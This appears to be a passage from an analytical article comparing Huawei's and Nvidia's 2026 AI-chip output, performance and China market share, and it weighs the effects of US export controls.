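The first three rows come from Epoch AI, whose 2026 totals are estimates. The last row comes from IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

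An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. At FP8, Huawei's 950 runs at 1,000 TFLOPS and the H100 at 1,979, so a 950 counts as 0.51 H100 equivalents. The older 910C counts as 0.79, based on its 16-bit speed. Huawei's expected 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs therefore come to about 880,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip is about 15 percent as fast, which gives it just under 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. In Epoch AI's most favourable case for Huawei, the figure is 6 percent.

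Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of the year, up from 572,000 in the first, to reach the estimated 1.5 million. That is a steep increase, so the estimate may be a little high.

### What the 2 percent estimate counts

Tim Fist expected Chinese companies to make "just 2 percent as many A.I. chips as foreign firms" in 2026, according to Tobin. The article does not explain how he made the estimate. Taken literally, it compares numbers of chips, so if each Chinese chip were a fifth as fast as a foreign one, China's output would provide 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent, of the computing power of foreign output. But if Fist had already adjusted for performance, the figure would stay at 2 percent, because multiplying by a fifth would count the difference in speed twice.

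The 2 percent figure does not fit the shipment data if it is a plain count of all Chinese chips. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips and the roughly 3 million that McGuire expected Google to make in 2025 add up to about 8.9 million. Two percent of that is 178,000, and Huawei shipped more than three times as many in China in six months. Foreign firms would have to make almost 29 million chips for Huawei's half-year shipments alone to equal 2 percent of their output.

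McGuire estimated that Cambricon could add about 12 percent to Huawei's computing power and Google about 34 percent to Nvidia's. Applying those percentages to Epoch AI's 2026 totals for Huawei and Nvidia puts the two Chinese companies' combined computing power at 3.2 percent of the two American companies'. Including AMD, Amazon and other designers would bring this closer to 2 percent.

Fist may also have counted only chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), although the article does not say so. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 240,000 such chips, or 2.7 percent of the 8.9 million. If Fist counted only these, multiplying by speed would be right, but the result would leave out most of the chips Huawei sells. The 2 percent figure is plausible for Chinese output as a whole only as a share of computing power.

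*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, gives a lower figure, putting 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips at less than 1 percent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. At 0.51 H100 equivalents each, the chips would come to 1.6 percent of Nvidia's output, or 1.2 percent of Nvidia's and Google's combined. The paper's estimate is therefore roughly right for those chips, but it leaves out the rest of Huawei's production.

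### Five times, seventeen times

McGuire compared the speed of the best American and Huawei chips in an analysis that the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. He found that the American chips were about five times as powerful and predicted that they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

McGuire compared the chips by total processing performance, the measure in US export rules, which multiplies TFLOPS by bits. The B300 scores 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, about 4.3 times the 910C's 780 × 16 = 12,480. The 950 scores only 8,000, so the B300's score is 6.75 times as high.

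The 950 scores lower than the 910C because it is a smaller chip, not because its silicon is worse. Its two processor dies cover about 800 mm², compared with 1,330 mm² in the 910C, and its score per square millimetre is about 7 percent higher. McGuire had taken the drop as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling.

The factor of seventeen depends on which chips are on sale at the same time. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, does 35 PFLOPS at FP4, 17.5 times as much as Huawei's 950. Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia originally planned for 2027, could be up to twice as fast as Rubin, or 17.5 times the speed Huawei originally planned for the 960.

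Both companies' schedules have changed since McGuire wrote. Huawei has brought the 960 series forward, while Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed to 2028. The next table uses the new dates to compare peak FP4 speeds. It assumes that both 960 chips reach the original target of 4 PFLOPS, twice the speed of the 950.

| Date | Nvidia | Huawei | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
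| 2026, before Rubin | B300: 13.5 PFLOPS | 950: 2 PFLOPS | 6.8 |
| After Rubin's launch, due in the second half of 2026 | Rubin: 35 PFLOPS | 950: 2 PFLOPS | 17.5 |
| First quarter of 2027 | Rubin: 35 PFLOPS | 960DT: 4 PFLOPS | 8.8 |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Rubin: 35 PFLOPS | 960PR: 4 PFLOPS | 8.8 |

On this schedule, the gap peaks around the end of 2026 and then halves. If Shilov's headline is right that the 960PR will be twice as fast at FP4 as expected, the ratio would fall to 4.4. McGuire's prediction for late 2027 now looks too high, at least for FP4.

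Training mostly needs more precise numbers than FP4. At FP8, the 960 does about 2 PFLOPS, roughly the same as an H100. According to Tobin, Huawei said in early 2026 that it needed almost two more years to match Nvidia's current chips. The 960 would match them only if "current" meant the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100.

Nvidia is also likely to pull ahead again. Its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack processor dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Huawei's comparable technique, LogicFolding, splits circuits between layers of silicon so some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of a long one across the chip. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is using it first in phone chips and will not bring it to Ascend until 2030.

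Large chips are much harder to stack than small ones. If 70 percent of 137 mm² phone dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800 mm² AI dies working. Stacking two untested dies would succeed 49 percent of the time for the phone chip and less than 2 percent for the AI chip, before any losses in bonding. Testing dies before stacking them would help, but most of the large dies would still be defective.

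### Faster chips and total output

A faster chip does not increase Huawei's total computing power if it uses proportionally more memory and silicon. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but has 288 GB of memory, while the 950DT has 96 or 144 GB. With a fixed supply of HBM, Huawei could make half as many 960DTs as 144 GB 950DTs, for the same total computing power. Compared with making the 96 GB version, the total would be a third lower.

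The processors have a similar problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 950 and 960 to use the same SMIC process and the 970 to use one only 20 percent denser. Huawei plans to quadruple speed between the 950 and the 970, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come from more silicon per chip or better design. Using more silicon per chip means getting fewer chips from each wafer. Huawei said at its 2025 conference that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time.

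Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could produce if Chinese factories supplied all its HBM:

| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.5% | 1% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4% | 3.2% |

By this estimate, Huawei's relative position improves, but the absolute gap in annual computing output grows from about 23 million H100 equivalents to nearly 100 million.

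Huawei's actual output may first fall relative to Nvidia's. Huawei will make about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, partly because it still has foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without the chips that use this stockpiled or smuggled HBM, the figure would be about 2 percent, mostly from the 950PR, which uses a slower type of memory. McGuire similarly expected Huawei's output to fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027, even in his most generous case.

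After that, much depends on China's memory factories. Epoch AI estimates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate is rough, and Nvidia will probably be making more by 2030.

### How Huawei can outsell Nvidia in China

In late September 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in sales in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He based the claim on Huawei's own figures and acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share were hard to gather. IDC's data showed Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, but Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 percent and Huawei's had almost doubled, so Huawei could have taken the lead by September.

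Revenue figures make the claim more credible. Wu's *Sources*, a Financial Times story, reports that Huawei expected AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, or an average of $3 billion a quarter for that year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The comparison is inexact because Huawei's revenue varies from quarter to quarter and Nvidia may have had other sales in China.

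Xu also said that Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for Chinese customers and supplied only a few abroad. Huawei can still lead in China, despite many unfilled orders, because the US and Chinese governments both limit Nvidia's sales there. Outside China, Nvidia sells millions of faster chips and Huawei sells very few.

Chinese suppliers together probably have more than half of their home market. The five that IDC named had 47 percent of shipments, and smaller Chinese suppliers had some of the remaining 19 percent. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) had reported in July that their share was past half.

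### The H200 sales that mostly didn't happen

The US decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China could have changed these figures. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029, but Nvidia shipped far fewer.

By July 2026, Washington had licensed more buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Beijing had been holding up imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, after Beijing began to approve imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips but that most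 had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power for them.

At the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*), so the $2.4 billion of sales in the third quarter was more than it had planned for. At a hypothetical $30,000 per chip, those sales would amount to 80,000 chips, less than 3 percent of McGuire's three million. The 80,000 chips would still have about 9 percent as much computing power as everything Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

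On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Jensen Huang stepped down, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the decision to tighter oversight by Nvidia's board and new US export rules. At the start of December, China still had Washington's permission to buy H200s, but Nvidia was not shipping any.

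In 2026 Beijing refused most H200 deliveries even after Washington had approved them. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 fits that explanation better than McGuire's earlier view that its refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. The partial opening in August suggests that Beijing also knew its companies were short of computing power.

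### Larger systems, better software and training at home

Huawei's large supernodes are the best argument that single-chip comparisons exaggerate the gap. They let slower chips share the work of a large model, but don't increase the number of chips. Under McGuire's most generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

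The largest systems also have uneven networks. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, all the chips can send data to each other simultaneously at the full 0.9 TB/s per chip. Each chip in Huawei's 8,192-chip system can send about 1 TB/s into the network, but distant chips share links that may become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge this, such as how much data can pass between the two halves of the system. Models with many small experts may run well anyway, because most of their messages are tiny.

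Better software could narrow the gap faster than better hardware. In one test on Nvidia's GB300 system, cited by Epoch AI, changing the program that served a model raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. A similar gain on Ascend would exceed two of Huawei's planned doublings in speed. Huawei has more room to improve because its software is less mature, and DeepSeek is now helping to improve it. But Nvidia's software is improving too, and developers can often use new methods on both companies' chips.

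Tests suggest that Huawei is further behind in use than its chips' peak speeds indicate. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, although its peak speed is 79 percent as high. If all of Huawei's chips had the same shortfall, their combined computing power in use would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's, rather than 4 percent. The test covered an older chip and older software, so the shortfall may be smaller now.

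Training is a harder test of a chip than inference. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba have since reported training on Chinese chips, which shows progress. But Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which US rules ban from export to China. If so, the quality of these models is poor evidence of how good Chinese chips are. An export lawyer told the outlet that the training may have happened in data centres abroad.

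Price is a stronger point in Huawei's favour. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip gives 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, but the two are equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that mainly generates text could therefore get reasonable value from the Huawei chip, provided the assumed price is right. If Huawei's recent 60 percent price increase had to be added to the $20,000, Nvidia would be ahead on bandwidth per dollar too.

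### Do export controls slow China or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls point to the small output. McGuire says Huawei's position is evidence that the controls are working, and DeepSeek has repeatedly said that its biggest constraint is access to computing power. McGuire helped run technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, so he is judging a policy he was close to. But Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion, that the controls limit the speed of each Huawei chip and, by restricting HBM and chipmaking equipment, the number Huawei can make.

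Smuggling weakens the controls, but an expert named Sanders told The Cipher Brief that they still work at the current level of smuggling. Sanders also said that chips able to verify their own location could reduce smuggling to almost nothing.

Opponents argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the ban, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). He had an obvious commercial interest, but the fall to 34 percent in IDC's figures supports his point. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own more effectively. Tech Policy Press adds that Chinese companies are designing software, networks and models for domestic hardware,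 which would be hard to reverse.

Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry well before the export controls, as its 2014 plan shows, but the controls probably made private companies more willing to go along with that goal. Xu said Chinese chips were slower than imported ones but that their supply was guaranteed, which matters to a company planning a data centre years ahead. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has described a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

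Both effects can happen at once because the controls cover different products. Banning finished chips reduces China's computing power but sends orders to Huawei, while banning lithography machines or HBM makes those orders harder to fill. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, takes this view, arguing that broad chip restrictions are hastening China's rise but supporting allied controls on chipmaking equipment, especially EUV machines.

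As of 2026, Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so another ban on Nvidia's chips would do little to raise its output in the next year or two. Extra orders could still help later by paying for research and giving developers a reason to improve the software. Selling more Nvidia chips to Chinese AI companies would give them computing power immediately, but it might not make them stop buying from Huawei. China's government kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips after the US allowed their sale.
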